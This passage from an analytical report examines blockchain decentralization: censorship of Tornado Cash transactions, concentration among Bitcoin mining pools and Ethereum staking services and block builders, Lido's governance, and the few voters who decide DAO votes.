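The 49-day recovery time is the immediate drop in entropy, 0.291 bits, divided by the subsequent gain of 0.006 bits a day, both taken from a model of Solana alone. Rounding in the daily gain alone allows anything from 45 to 53 days. The same calculation gives about 33 days for the number of validators needed for a majority. These measures of how widely control is spread recovered much faster than the total number of active validators. Solana had been gaining 3.5 active validators a day before the shutdown and gained about 1.8 a day afterwards. At that pace, replacing the 337 it lost would take six months.

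Ju and colleagues contrast this with Bitcoin's slow recovery and credit the flexibility of tokens, though they acknowledge that the shocks differed in kind and severity. But Hetzner took away validators' servers and left their tokens untouched, so the recovery mostly shows that other servers were easy to rent. A closer parallel to the Chinese ban would be a government freezing a large part of the staked tokens, which validators could not fix by renting servers.

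### Ethereum moves from mining to staking

Ethereum replaced mining with staking on 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge. Ju and colleagues had no suitable chain to compare it with, so they fit one line to Ethereum's daily entropy before the Merge and another after, then measured the jump between them. Entropy rose by 1.27 bits, and the number of accounts producing blocks rose from about 50 to more than 700.

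The upgrade was hardly an outside shock, because the staking system had been running alongside the old chain, and paying its validators, since December 2020. Ju and colleagues argue that repeated delays and the scale of the upgrade made its effects hard to anticipate, but newcomers had 21 months to join before their blocks counted. A jump on a single day is therefore not evidence of how fast people can enter.

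The jump is also a poor measure of control. Ju and colleagues write that neither the Nakamoto coefficient nor HHI changed significantly, and conclude that flexibility broadens participation without redistributing power at the top. But their printed estimates show significant improvement in both, with the Nakamoto coefficient rising by 1.3 and HHI falling by 0.035. Their conclusion still holds up reasonably well, because hundreds of extra producers raised the number needed for a majority only from about three to a little over four. The Gini coefficient also rose by 0.124, which helps reconcile these results with Tylinski and colleagues' finding that power became more unequal.

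The result depends even more on whom they counted. Specialist builders began assembling blocks for validators on the day of the Merge, and the block reward often went to the builder. Ju and colleagues traced payments inside each block to find the validator who proposed it. When they skipped this step and counted whoever received the reward, entropy rose by only about 0.5 bits and then slowly declined. Both counts are legitimate, but the second comes closer to measuring effective control over whose transactions go through, because builders choose the contents of the blocks they assemble.

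The accounts may also share owners, so these figures are a best case. Staking 3,200 ether costs the same under one account name as under a hundred, so the expense of taking part doesn't make large-scale splitting unlikely, although Ju and colleagues argue that it does. Their better argument is that splitting should not bias a before-and-after comparison if it is equally common in both periods. This is reasonable for the Chinese ban but much weaker for the Merge, which replaced the accounts being counted.

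Resource flexibility remains a sensible hypothesis, but the support for it is thin. It comes from three events, each with its own peculiarities, and only one of them exposed two kinds of resource to the same shock. Flexibility is also not always protective. As Ju and colleagues note, owners of machines with no other use have a reason to keep mining when rewards fall, and resources that are easy to acquire are also easy for an attacker to acquire.

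### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The fourth shock tested whether a government could stop particular transactions on a blockchain. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that hides the trail of a payment. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool, and later withdraw the same amount to a new address with a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits. Since 2020 nobody, including its developers, has been able to alter its main contracts. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

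OFAC had sanctioned Blender.io, a Bitcoin service with a similar purpose, three months earlier. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) tracked activity at both. Blender, which operated like an ordinary company and held its customers' coins, stopped completely. Deposits and withdrawals at Tornado Cash fell from 16,347 in July to 1,630 in October but never reached zero. Decentralization kept the program running, but most of its users left. Most people had reached it through services that someone could switch off. The website went offline, and Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed token USDC, froze the USDC inside the contracts.

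*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern up to the end of 2023. Average weekly transactions were 72% below their earlier level. However, balances in the smaller pools grew, and since users hide among one another's deposits, the program still offered some privacy.

### The rise and fall of filtered blocks

Some block producers began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions before the Merge. Ethermine, a mining pool with 22% of Ethereum's computing power, included them in about 203 blocks a day before the sanctions and 21 a day afterward, a much steeper fall than at other large pools.

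After the Merge, much of the filtering happened at relays, services that pass finished blocks from builders to validators. The largest belonged to Flashbots, a company that also wrote the software connecting validators to relays. By 15 November 2022 its relay had delivered 203,971 blocks, 46% of all blocks since the Merge, and Wahrstätter and colleagues found no Tornado Cash transaction in any of them. Validators took the highest bid, which usually came through Flashbots, so transactions could be filtered out even if validators did not favor censorship.

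*More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* (Haig) reported that the daily share of blocks from sanction-compliant relays had passed half by mid-October. The share peaked at 79% on 21 November, according to CoinDesk (2023), and was below half again by mid-February. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) put it at 27% by May 2023. By then, more than 60% of validators were using relays that did not filter, such as Ultra Sound Money and Agnostic. The share fell without a change to the protocol because other people set up relays and validators connected to them, as free entry is supposed to allow.

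These percentages describe the route that blocks took. Most blocks would have contained no Tornado Cash transaction anyway, and filtering was imperfect. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, a 2023 measurement study, found sanctioned transactions in blocks from every relay that promised to exclude them, especially around days when OFAC updated its list.

### Whether the transactions got through

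Tornado Cash transactions still got into blocks, but with a delay. In November 2022, they waited 29.3 seconds on average, against 8.7 seconds for other transactions that paid similar fees and ended up in the same blocks. In August, Buterin had estimated in Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* that if 80% of validators filtered, an excluded transaction would still get in after five blocks, or about a minute.

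If a share c of blocks is closed to a transaction, it needs 1/(1 − c) attempts on average, and Ethereum offers one every 12 seconds. With 80% of blocks closed, it needs five attempts, and with 99% closed, it needs 100, which take 20 minutes. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured an extra delay of 20.6 seconds, about what one would expect with 63% of blocks closed. A few willing producers are therefore enough to keep a payment system open. But even seconds can be costly for a trade whose price is moving, and some researchers count any such delay as censorship. For example, *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) defines censorship by the number of blocks a transaction misses.

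This arithmetic holds only if validators who filter their own blocks still accept everyone else's. If validators with a majority of the stake refused to build on blocks containing sanctioned transactions, they could exclude those transactions permanently. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of Gnosis, warned of this when the share of filtered blocks passed half. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no mining or staking protocol can resist censorship by a majority. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt at such censorship. Ethereum's openness in those months depended on its validators' restraint as well as its design.

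The recovery among relays was also less secure than it looked. On 17 August 2023 a US court ruled that OFAC could sanction smart contracts, the self-running programs that make up Tornado Cash. Brownworth and colleagues found that within weeks, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders they tracked, a single firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the transactions that were still included. Titan had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February, so the average wait would have been under two minutes even if no other builder had accepted them. But access now depended heavily on one company's decision, which relay data alone would not have shown.

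Money does not seem to explain why some producers kept including Tornado Cash transactions. Blocks with those transactions earned lower priority fees, the tips users pay for quick inclusion, even among blocks from the same builder. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. The inference isn't certain, because fees are only part of a builder's income, but it suggests that conviction kept the system open when profit gave little reason to, a factor the economic models leave out. If so, openness depended on the views of a handful of firms, most of which changed course quickly after the 2023 ruling.

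Six Ethereum users sued over the sanctions a month after the blacklisting. They lost in the 2023 ruling, but in November 2024 an appeals court decided that contracts nobody can alter are not property that OFAC may block. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Use has only partly recovered since then, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025).

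## Who produces the blocks: mining pools, staking services and block builders

Tornado Cash transactions kept reaching Ethereum because a few block producers were willing to include them. This openness depends on how many producers decide independently, and that number differs between steps of block production. On Bitcoin, one company may own a mining machine while another chooses the transactions for the block it mines. On Ethereum, the owner of the staked ether, the operator of the validator, the builder of the block and the relay that delivers it can be four separate parties.

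### Who decides inside a mining pool

A pool's manager drafts the next block, including its transactions, and sends members jobs based on this template. Members' machines search for a solution and submit near misses, called shares, to show how much work they have done. According to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025), major pools mostly use a scheme that pays a fixed amount per share, whether or not the pool finds a block.

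People say that Foundry, the largest pool, has 30% of Bitcoin's computing power because it writes the block templates for that share. Its customers own most of the machines and can point them at another pool within minutes, as many miners did in 2014 when the pool GHash.io approached a majority.

Ownership of the machines is harder to measure. Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated in 2021 that about 50 miners, or 0.1% of the total, controlled close to half of Bitcoin's computing power. That is concentrated, but 50 owners would find it much harder to agree to censor someone than two or three pool managers would. The estimate is now out of date because China's ban on mining has since reshuffled the industry.

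### Several pools, one template

Most pools write their names into the blocks they find, and most statistics rely on those names. 0xB10C, a pseudonymous Bitcoin developer who records the jobs that pools send out, showed in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) that counting these names overstates the number of independent managers.

A job contains a series of fingerprints instead of a list of transactions. The first fingerprint covers one transaction, the next two, the next four, and so on. If two pools send the same fingerprint in the same position, they have chosen the same transactions, in the same order, for that part of the block. 0xB10C's similarity score gives half the weight to the last fingerprint, a quarter to the one before it, and so on, because later fingerprints cover more transactions. Two pools that match on only the first seven of ten fingerprints score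 12.5%.

Between June and September 2024, 0xB10C collected 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations. Two pools that probably ran unmodified software scored 1%. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, AntPool and BTC.com 98%, and AntPool and Braiins 32%. Over a month, nine pools with some such connection made 37.6% of blocks, more than Foundry's 31.3%. AntPool made only 24.8% under its own name. Foundry and these nine pools contribute about 0.16 to the HHI if counted separately, or 0.24 if the nine count as one.

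0xB10C cautions that none of this proves a single entity runs all nine, and some of the connections are loose. Later evidence strengthened the case for a core group. In March 2025, AntPool and four other pools sent out jobs for invalid blocks that tried to create more new coins than Bitcoin allows. 0xB10C's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* traced this to a probable bug in AntPool's code. Five pools running independently written code would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* states outright that the smaller pools pass on AntPool's jobs and build no templates themselves.

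Nobody outside the pools knows why they do it. No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* reports a rumor that Bitmain, the mining-machine maker that owns AntPool, insures small pools against bad luck if they use its templates. Such insurance would make sense, because a small pool's results vary more. A pool with 1% of the computing power finds about ten blocks a week, and that number typically varies by about 32%, compared with about 6% for a pool with 30% of the power. A small pool that has promised its members fixed pay has to cover the bad weeks from its own funds. Cong and colleagues argued that miners can reduce their risk by spreading machines over several pools, but fixed pay shifts the risk to the pools, and small pools may need a big one to take it on.

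By May 2024 the group had about 40% of the network, according to mainnet.observer's *Mining Centralization Index (with proxy pools)*. A pool of that size has roughly an even chance of outpacing everyone else for six blocks (0xB10C, *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, 2025), the depth at which many merchants treat a payment as settled.

### Bitcoin mining and the turn to AI

In 2026, some large mining companies were turning sites and power contracts over to AI data centers, and Bitcoin's computing power fell below one zettahash (10²¹ guesses) per second. The fall has been gradual and uneven. Computing power was back above a zettahash in the week to 22 October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). The protocol resets the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks to keep blocks about ten minutes apart, so difficulty follows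 computing power with a short delay. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reports that difficulty dropped by that amount on 14 November. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) shows that it regained most of the loss on 27 November, reaching a level that corresponds to about 1.04 zettahashes per second.

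Mining pools' shares hardly changed between 0xB10C's April 2025 figures and those in *Block Template Construction*, an undated company page from Spark. Foundry went from 30% to 30.1%, AntPool from 19% to 18.3%, ViaBTC from 14.5% to 13.0% and MARA Pool from 5% to 5.7%, while F2Pool stayed at 10%. Spark's page also lists SpiderPool at 8.8%. Its numbers imply a network hashrate of roughly one zettahash per second, which fits late 2025 or 2026. The big increase in concentration came earlier, around 2022 and 2023.

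| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | about 35% | about 75% |
| December 2023 | over 55% | 90% |
| Spark's undated figures | 48% | 86% |
| 2023 to early 2025, counting AntPool and its apparent partners as one pool | 60–70% | 96–99% |

Miners' turn to AI may have changed who owns the machines, but pool shares can't show this because machines can change hands without changing pools. Ownership could become more or less concentrated. A company whose site suits an AI data center gives up more income by mining, which raises its real cost of mining in Arnosti and Weinberg's model. If the largest miners have most of those sites, their departure spreads ownership. But Makarov and Schoar found that mining became more concentrated when the price of bitcoin fell, so periods of low income seem to hurt small miners more.

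Binance, the largest crypto exchange, announced that it would close its mining pool on 10 November 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, a machine-written summary of the announcement, reports that the pool had shrunk from 26 exahashes (thousandths of a zettahash) per second in December to 8.2, under 1% of the network. The concern in the title seems overdone, because the closure probably did not remove an independent decision-maker. 0xB10C's data show that Binance Pool switched in August 2024 to the template it shared with AntPool.

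Few miners do without a pool manager. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) gives the count up to 28 November, which is fewer than one in a thousand of all blocks. Two newer protocols, Stratum V2 and DATUM, let miners choose their own transactions and still share income through a pool. Spark puts Ocean, which uses DATUM, at about 2% of computing power, up from under 1% in April 2025, and DMND, which uses Stratum V2, at under 1%, up from zero. Ocean also offered ready-made templates in 2024, so the share of computing power whose owners choose their own transactions may be lower than these figures suggest. Both protocols work, but a miner earns nothing extra by using them, which fits the indifference that Cong and colleagues' model assumes.

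### Lido, the exchanges and the institutions

Staking has pools too. Lido, a service governed by a DAO, accepts any amount of ether, so its users don't need the 32 ether that a validator requires. It passes the ether to companies that run validators and gives each depositor a token called stETH, which they can sell or borrow against while the ether stays locked.

In May 2022 Lido had 32.5% of all staked ether, just under the one-third share needed to stop new blocks from becoming final. People in the Ethereum community asked it to cap its size. Shen (2022) quoted Alex Svanevik, a member of Lido's DAO, who thought a cap was premature and warned that a more centralized service without one could easily overtake Lido.

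Lido adopted no cap, but its share of staked ether still fell. It was 25% in July 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Lido faces three-year low in Ethereum staking market amid stETH depeg turmoil*, and 23.4% in February 2026, according to *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026). The research firm Four Pillars put it at 20.7% in June. In August, Lido's *Staking Modules Updates* equated 9% of Lido's stake with 2.03% of all staked ether, which implies a share of about 22.6%. The decline may have paused, or Four Pillars and Lido may calculate the share differently.

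Lido's staked ether more than doubled, from 4.1 million to 8.6 million, but its share fell because the total grew faster. Four Pillars attributes much of the recent growth in the total to institutions, such as exchange-traded funds, the ether-holding company BitMine and the asset manager Grayscale. These institutions prefer to stake directly or through a specialist contractor, because they care more about compliance and control than about a tradable token.

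It is doubtful that this has spread control. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon of Lido calls the exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Binance the real danger, and the article puts their combined share at about 30% of staked ether, mostly run in-house. If that is right, Lido and the three exchanges together have about half. But the 30% figure may be too high. *Your Loss is My Gain* puts Coinbase at about 5%, which would leave an implausible 25% for Kraken and Binance, although labels on a public ledger can miss some of an exchange's accounts. Shannon also has an obvious interest in the comparison.

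His point about who runs the validators is fair, though. Lido's report for the end of 2025 shows 36 professional operators with practically equal stakes, each running about 0.71% of Ethereum's validators. Together they handled 91% of Lido's ether, and smaller operators handled the rest. The operators hold the keys that sign blocks, so for decisions about signing, Lido is closer to 36 parties than to one. But its DAO chooses the operators, limits how much stake each may have and keeps the list of approved relays, so Lido counts as one party for admission to the system. When ether moves from Lido to an exchange that runs its own validators, Lido's share falls, but the number of people who would have to agree to censor transactions may fall too.

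### Why the measured spread can rise

Suppose three staking services hold 26%, 15% and 10% of the stake, and seven other stakers hold 7% each. The entropy is 3.1 bits, the same as for about nine equal parties. If 490 small stakers with 0.1% each replace the seven, the entropy rises to 6.1 bits, the same as for about 70 equal parties. But the three services still hold 51%, and the Nakamoto coefficient is still 3. Ju and colleagues' finding that Ethereum's entropy rose when it switched to staking is therefore compatible with a few services holding much of the stake.

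The number of validators is a poor measure of how widely staking is spread, because one operator can run thousands. Until May 2025, a validator could earn rewards on at most 32 ether, so a company with 6,400 ether needed 200 validators to earn rewards on all of it. The Pectra upgrade raised the limit to 2,048 ether, and the same company now needs only four. *When Staking Rewards Compound* (2026) found that about 40% of the validators using the new format already had more than 1,024 ether. A fall in the validator count after Pectra is therefore not evidence that staking has become more concentrated.

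*Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (2026) argues for counting solo stakers, who control their own keys, instead of validators. This is a better measure of independence, but the ledger does not record who is a solo staker. Aldridge (2026), in *Where Does Ethereum Validators' Money Go?*, traces money from validators' wallets to where it eventually collects, since many wallets can send money to the same recipient. Shared destinations can suggest hidden concentration but do not prove it, because unrelated stakers may send their income to the same exchange.

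### How concentration moved to the builders

Ethereum left block assembly to competing builders so that validators skilled at trading would not out-earn the rest. The system works like this, every 12 seconds:

1. Users and trading firms send transactions to builders, often privately.
2. Each builder arranges the transactions into the most profitable block it can and sends it to a relay with a bid, the amount it will pay the validator.
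3. The relay shows the validator the bids but not the contents of the blocks.
4. The validator signs the highest bid, and the relay then releases the full block to the network.
5. The builder keeps whatever the block earned beyond the bid.

Builders now have the advantage that comes from trading skill, and private transactions make that advantage self-reinforcing. A builder that receives transactions nobody else has can bid more and win more often. Trading firms want their transactions in the next block, so they send them to the builder most likely to win. In *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024) describe a chicken-and-egg problem for new builders: they need special transactions to make a profit, and a large market share to attract those transactions.

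Researchers found that three builders made 80% of auctioned blocks between October 2023 and March 2024. Titan made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks in 2023, and the trading-technology company Talos put its 2026 share at 47.6%. Rated's *PBS Landscape*, an undated snapshot covering about a day's blocks, puts Titan at 50.6%, BuilderNet at 29.9% and a newer firm, Quasar, at 15.5%. Together these three made 96% of the blocks in the snapshot, and the HHI was about 0.37, well above any value measured for Bitcoin's pools.

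BuilderNet was meant as a remedy, since it lets several builders share the transactions they receive. Titan's main rival, Beaverbuild, joined it (Coin Metrics, *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*). The investment firm Greenfield found that Beaverbuild's most valuable suppliers then largely switched to Titan, which now builds about half of blocks but takes 80 to 85% of the surplus that builders keep. Greenfield has invested in Titan's parent company, as Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) disclose in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, so it is not a neutral observer. Still, the finding is awkward for d/acc, because one of the two leading builders tried to share power and then lost suppliers to the other, which hadn't.

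A builder that produces half the blocks is much less dangerous than a staker that holds half the stake. It can't reverse payments, because validators decide which chain is valid, and any validator can ignore the auction and build a block alone. But builders can delay transactions. If the three largest refused a transaction and everyone else accepted it, it would wait 25 blocks on average, or five minutes.

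Relays are a smaller bottleneck than they were when Flashbots delivered nearly half of all blocks. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* names Ultrasound, which does not filter, as the largest relay. It also describes builders moving their machines closer to relays to bid faster, which adds another fixed cost for newcomers. The choice of relays can also shrink. In August 2026, Lido told its operators that bloXroute was closing one of its relays and that those who wanted to stay with the company could use its "Regulated" relay.

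### The programs that validators run

Ethereum validators run a consensus client, the program they use to agree on the chain, and an execution client, which processes transactions. If validators with more than a third of the stake use the same client, a bug in it could stop blocks from becoming final. If they have more than two thirds, the bug could make a faulty block final.

Ethereum's community succeeded in reducing the share of Prysm, a consensus client. But by the end of 2025 another consensus client, Lighthouse, had a 50.95% share, up five points in a year, according to Lido. This suggests that keeping usage spread across clients takes continual effort.

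Lido is the most concentrated staking service, but its validators use a more diverse mix of client software than the network as a whole. No consensus client has a share above 33% among them, and Geth, the execution client that dominated Ethereum in 2017, was down to 37% among Lido's professional operators. This is partly because Lido's DAO can press its operators to diversify, while nobody has that influence over thousands of independent stakers.

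Solana's block production is far more spread out than Bitcoin's or Ethereum's, but over 94% of its stake runs one client, Jito, according to the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026).

### Ethereum's remedies so far

A distributed validator splits one signing key among several computers so that, for example, any three of four can sign together. If four independent operators each hold a part, none of them controls the validator alone. At the end of 2025, Lido had 22,233 such validators holding 1.99% of all staked ether, more than four times the amount a year earlier. But about 39% of them belonged to Lido's professional operators, after the DAO allowed a single operator to hold all the parts of a key. Splitting a key among its own machines protects a company better against crashes but doesn't reduce its control. By August 2026, Lido had also wound down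 the 70 smaller clusters in which separate operators shared validators, keeping ten larger ones.

Lido's open module, which anyone can join with a deposit, has done better. Lido's DAO raised the module's limit from 3% to 5% of Lido's stake in late 2025, and by August 2026 a committee was proposing 9%. At the end of 2025, most of the module's operators had qualified as independent community stakers. Even at 9%, the module would hold only about 2% of all staked ether.

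Two other remedies would change the protocol. One would write builder separation into Ethereum, making a builder's bid a binding commitment that validators enforce, so nobody would have to trust a relay. Lido's August update still listed this as planned for the Glamsterdam upgrade. BlockEden.xyz expects less filtering after the change, because relays are the easiest place to impose a blacklist. Less filtering by relays is plausible, but the change does not address private transactions, so there is little reason to expect Titan's share to fall.

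Forced inclusion lists would limit builders' power to exclude transactions. A small committee of randomly chosen validators lists transactions that the next block must contain if there is room, and other validators refuse to support a block that leaves them out. With a committee of 16, as in the leading design, a transaction that only 10% of validators are willing to list has an 81% chance of being listed for any given block. The lists would not reduce concentration among builders, but they would make it matter much less for censorship. Inclusion lists were not yet running on Ethereum in August 2026, and the upgrade after Glamsterdam, called Hegotá, is not due until 2027.

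### Other chains

Tylinski and colleagues compared five blockchains from January 2022 to July 2024 and ranked Hedera as the most equal and Algorand as the least. They invert the Gini coefficient, so 1 means perfect equality. The table converts their approximate values back to the usual scale.

| Chain | Participants counted | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hedera | 32 nodes | 0.1 |
| Bitcoin, from 2023 | 27 pools and miners | just over 0.6 |
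| Ethereum, mining | 44 pools and miners | 0.7 |
| Ethereum, staking | 100 pools and stakers | 0.85 |
| Cardano | 2,648 pools and stakers | just over 0.85 |
| Algorand | 18,200 addresses | close to 1 |

The ranking almost follows the order of the middle column. Longer lists include more tiny participants, which inflate the Gini coefficient. Ethereum's inequality appeared to jump when it switched to staking, but its list also grew from 44 names to 100, which may explain at least part of the jump. Hedera's first place has a simpler explanation, which is that an organization decides who may run its nodes, and it is much easier to keep power equal among 32 invited members than on a network that anyone can join.

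## Who holds the tokens and who decides the votes

Lido's DAO chooses the companies that run about a fifth of Ethereum's validators, so control over that stake depends partly on who votes in the DAO. Holders of governance tokens vote on similar questions at many services built on Ethereum, including Uniswap (a program for swapping tokens), Aave and Compound (lending programs), and ENS (which gives accounts readable names).

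### Counting the holders

In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) used Ethereum's records up to June 2025 to reconstruct who owned five governance tokens. The Gini coefficient of holdings was above 0.99 for Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap. Nouns, a small DAO that auctions its tokens, had a coefficient of 0.75.

A Gini coefficient of 0.99 is weaker evidence of concentrated control than it looks, because almost any widely traded token will have one that high. In June 2026, 386,029 addresses held Uniswap's token, UNI, and the bottom 99% of them had only 1.6% of the supply. If the top 1% had split the rest equally, the coefficient would still be at least 0.97, but it would take nearly 2,000 holders to form a majority. The coefficient also counts an exchange's wallet as one rich holder and the DAO's own treasury as another, although treasury tokens shouldn't be used to vote.

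Liu and colleagues show where their 21-fold range in UNI's HHI comes from. They compared UNI with LINK, the token of the data service Chainlink, over the same 90 days in spring 2026. The table gives their results converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Whose holdings count | HHI, Chainlink | HHI, Uniswap |
|---|---|---|
| Every address with a balance | 0.014 | 0.087 |
| Only addresses active in those 90 days | 0.014 | 0.234 |
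| Everyone except the "burn" address | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| Everyone except the burn address and the issuer | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Every address, merging those known to share an owner | 0.056 | 0.096 |

About four equal holders would produce an HHI of 0.234, and about 90 would produce 0.011. Uniswap's governance contracts hold 28% of UNI, and another 11% is in a burn address that nobody can spend from. Without these, the two tokens are about equally concentrated, although UNI looked six times worse in the first row. Counting only active addresses makes UNI look more concentrated, because just 4% of holders moved any UNI and the treasury makes up more of what remains. UNI's Gini coefficient barely changed across these versions.

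How concentrated UNI looks depends as much on the comparison as on the measure. Its holdings look extremely unequal next to US household wealth, which has a Gini coefficient of about 0.75 according to Liu and colleagues. By HHI, UNI looks ordinary next to US banking, at about 0.09, and well spread next to the card market of Visa and Mastercard, at about 0.52. These comparisons do little to show who could win a vote.

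A Uniswap proposal needs 40 million votes, 4% of the supply, to reach its quorum, the minimum for a valid result. Liu and colleagues found that two addresses able to vote hold that much between them. The pair would have to register their tokens before voting, and others could still outvote them, since holders had registered about 192 million UNI by September 2025. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the two could rewrite the rules by acting together is therefore too strong. Messias and Ide found that it took 16 accounts to reach half of the registered votes. The number of accounts needed to control a vote thus depends on turnout, ranging from two if nobody else votes to 16 if all registered votes are cast.

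### How few voters it takes

Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, found that an average of 2.84 voters supplied half the votes on a Compound proposal. One reason so few people decided these votes was the fee for voting on the blockchain, which averaged $7.88 and once reached $294, regardless of how many tokens the voter held.

In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) counted the votes available instead of the votes cast. This gives higher numbers because many accounts never use their votes. Only about 20 accounts took part in the average Compound vote. Messias and Ide repeated the count three years later.

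| Accounts needed for half of the available votes | March 2022 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 1 |

Compound and Uniswap became somewhat less concentrated, but their Gini coefficients stayed near 0.99 and would not have shown the change. The alarming ENS figure may be misleading, since the single dominant account could be a safeguard for the DAO rather than a person who has captured it. A later study of 48 DAOs found that ENS had registered some of its own treasury tokens to vote, and cites a forum post introducing a veto account.

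*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 of the DAOs on Ethereum that had the largest treasuries in May 2024. It leaves out DAOs that had not voted in the previous six months and those that reserve decisions for a small group. The study examined the code that runs each DAO and recorded who held the tokens on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48 (81%), the ten largest holders have more than half the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that fewer than ten participants held a majority in 17 of 21 systems, also 81%. The samples differ, but there is no sign of a large improvement between the two studies.

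The large voters are often insiders. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) found that in about a fifth of DAOs, the project's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves.

### Registration

In 36 of the 48 DAOs, holders must register their governance tokens before the tokens can be used to vote, usually by sending a transaction that assigns the votes to themselves or someone else. Registration should exclude tokens that should not count, such as those in the treasury or those promised to employees who have not yet earned them. But Pahari and colleagues found that employees' unearned tokens could be used to vote in five DAOs.

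They report that, on average, holders have registered about 21% of outstanding tokens, a count that excludes treasury and unearned tokens. That figure matches the median in their data. The mean is nearer 28% because a few DAOs register tokens automatically or admit only registered holders. Identity checks discourage registration most. Goldfinch, a lending DAO that requires them, has 0.43% of its tokens registered.

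One cause is that people leave tokens with an exchange, or deposit them in a lending program to earn interest. Most exchanges and lending programs have no way to pass the votes back to the customer. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs hold more tokens than are registered to vote. Letting exchanges vote with their customers' tokens could give them too much power. Binance registered its customers' UNI in 2022, but protests led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. Lido doesn't require registration, and Binance is the largest holder of its token. Pahari and colleagues think Binance could guarantee the result of a Lido vote.

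Exchanges explain only part of the gap, though. They hold just over 10% of outstanding tokens on average, and lending programs and decentralized exchanges hold another 3.5%. Even allowing for exchanges that Pahari and colleagues missed, most unregistered tokens seem to belong to people who could register and haven't. Lack of interest may keep these people from voting more than the registration requirement does. A better test of the requirement's effect would be whether more people decide votes in the 12 DAOs without it.

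### Lock-ups and the firms that collect votes

Buyers can acquire a large block of tokens the day before a vote, vote themselves money from the treasury, and sell the tokens the next day. To prevent this, 15 of the 48 DAOs give votes only to holders who lock up their tokens. Some make holders wait a week or two to get their tokens back, while others give more votes for longer locks. At Balancer, a token exchange, 100 tokens locked for a year carry 100 votes; locked for six months, they carry 50. Votes shrink as the end of the lock approaches, so holders who want full voting power must keep renewing it.

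At Curve, another token exchange, the longest lock is four years. Holders want long locks because the DAO pays out profits in proportion to votes, but few people want to be unable to sell for four years. Intermediaries such as Convex solve the problem for them:

1. The holder hands Curve tokens to Convex, which locks them for the maximum time and keeps renewing the lock.
2. Convex gives the holder a substitute token, which the holder can sell at any time.
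3. Convex passes on the profits, minus a fee.
4. Convex keeps the votes.

The arrangement resembles Lido's stETH, and it has been just as popular. Convex has 53% of the votes at Curve and 46% at Frax. Aura has 65% at Balancer, and StakeDAO has 57% at Angle. At three of these four DAOs, a single intermediary can therefore decide any ordinary vote.

These majorities require only a small share of all tokens. Holders have locked about 38% of all Curve tokens. Convex locks its tokens for the maximum time, so its share of the votes should be at least as large as its share of the locked tokens. Convex therefore needs no more than about 20% of the supply for its majority. At Angle, where holders have locked 1.6% of the supply, StakeDAO needs less than 1%.

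Holders who lock Convex's own token vote on what Convex does. But in 2023, according to Messias and colleagues, three of five appointed signers carried out Convex's decisions and could refuse any they considered harmful. Curve's voters have moved the decision into another DAO with many of the same weaknesses.

Lock-ups do seem to stop vote buying, the attack they were meant for. An earlier survey collected 28 attacks on DAOs. Ten involved buying votes, and none of the ten hit a DAO with lock-ups. Ten is a small number, so luck could account for some of this, but the logic is sound, because an attacker who has to stay invested loses money when the attack destroys the token's price. Lock-ups give less protection against a large holder who is willing to stay. At Balancer, one such holder voted for measures that benefited the holder at the exchange's expense.

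Lock-ups are the clearest example of how a protective rule can concentrate control. Curve's designers wanted patient voters, so they required holders to lock up their tokens to vote, which created a business in collecting votes from holders who didn't want to wait. A shorter lock would reduce the demand for that business but also give less protection.

### Delegation

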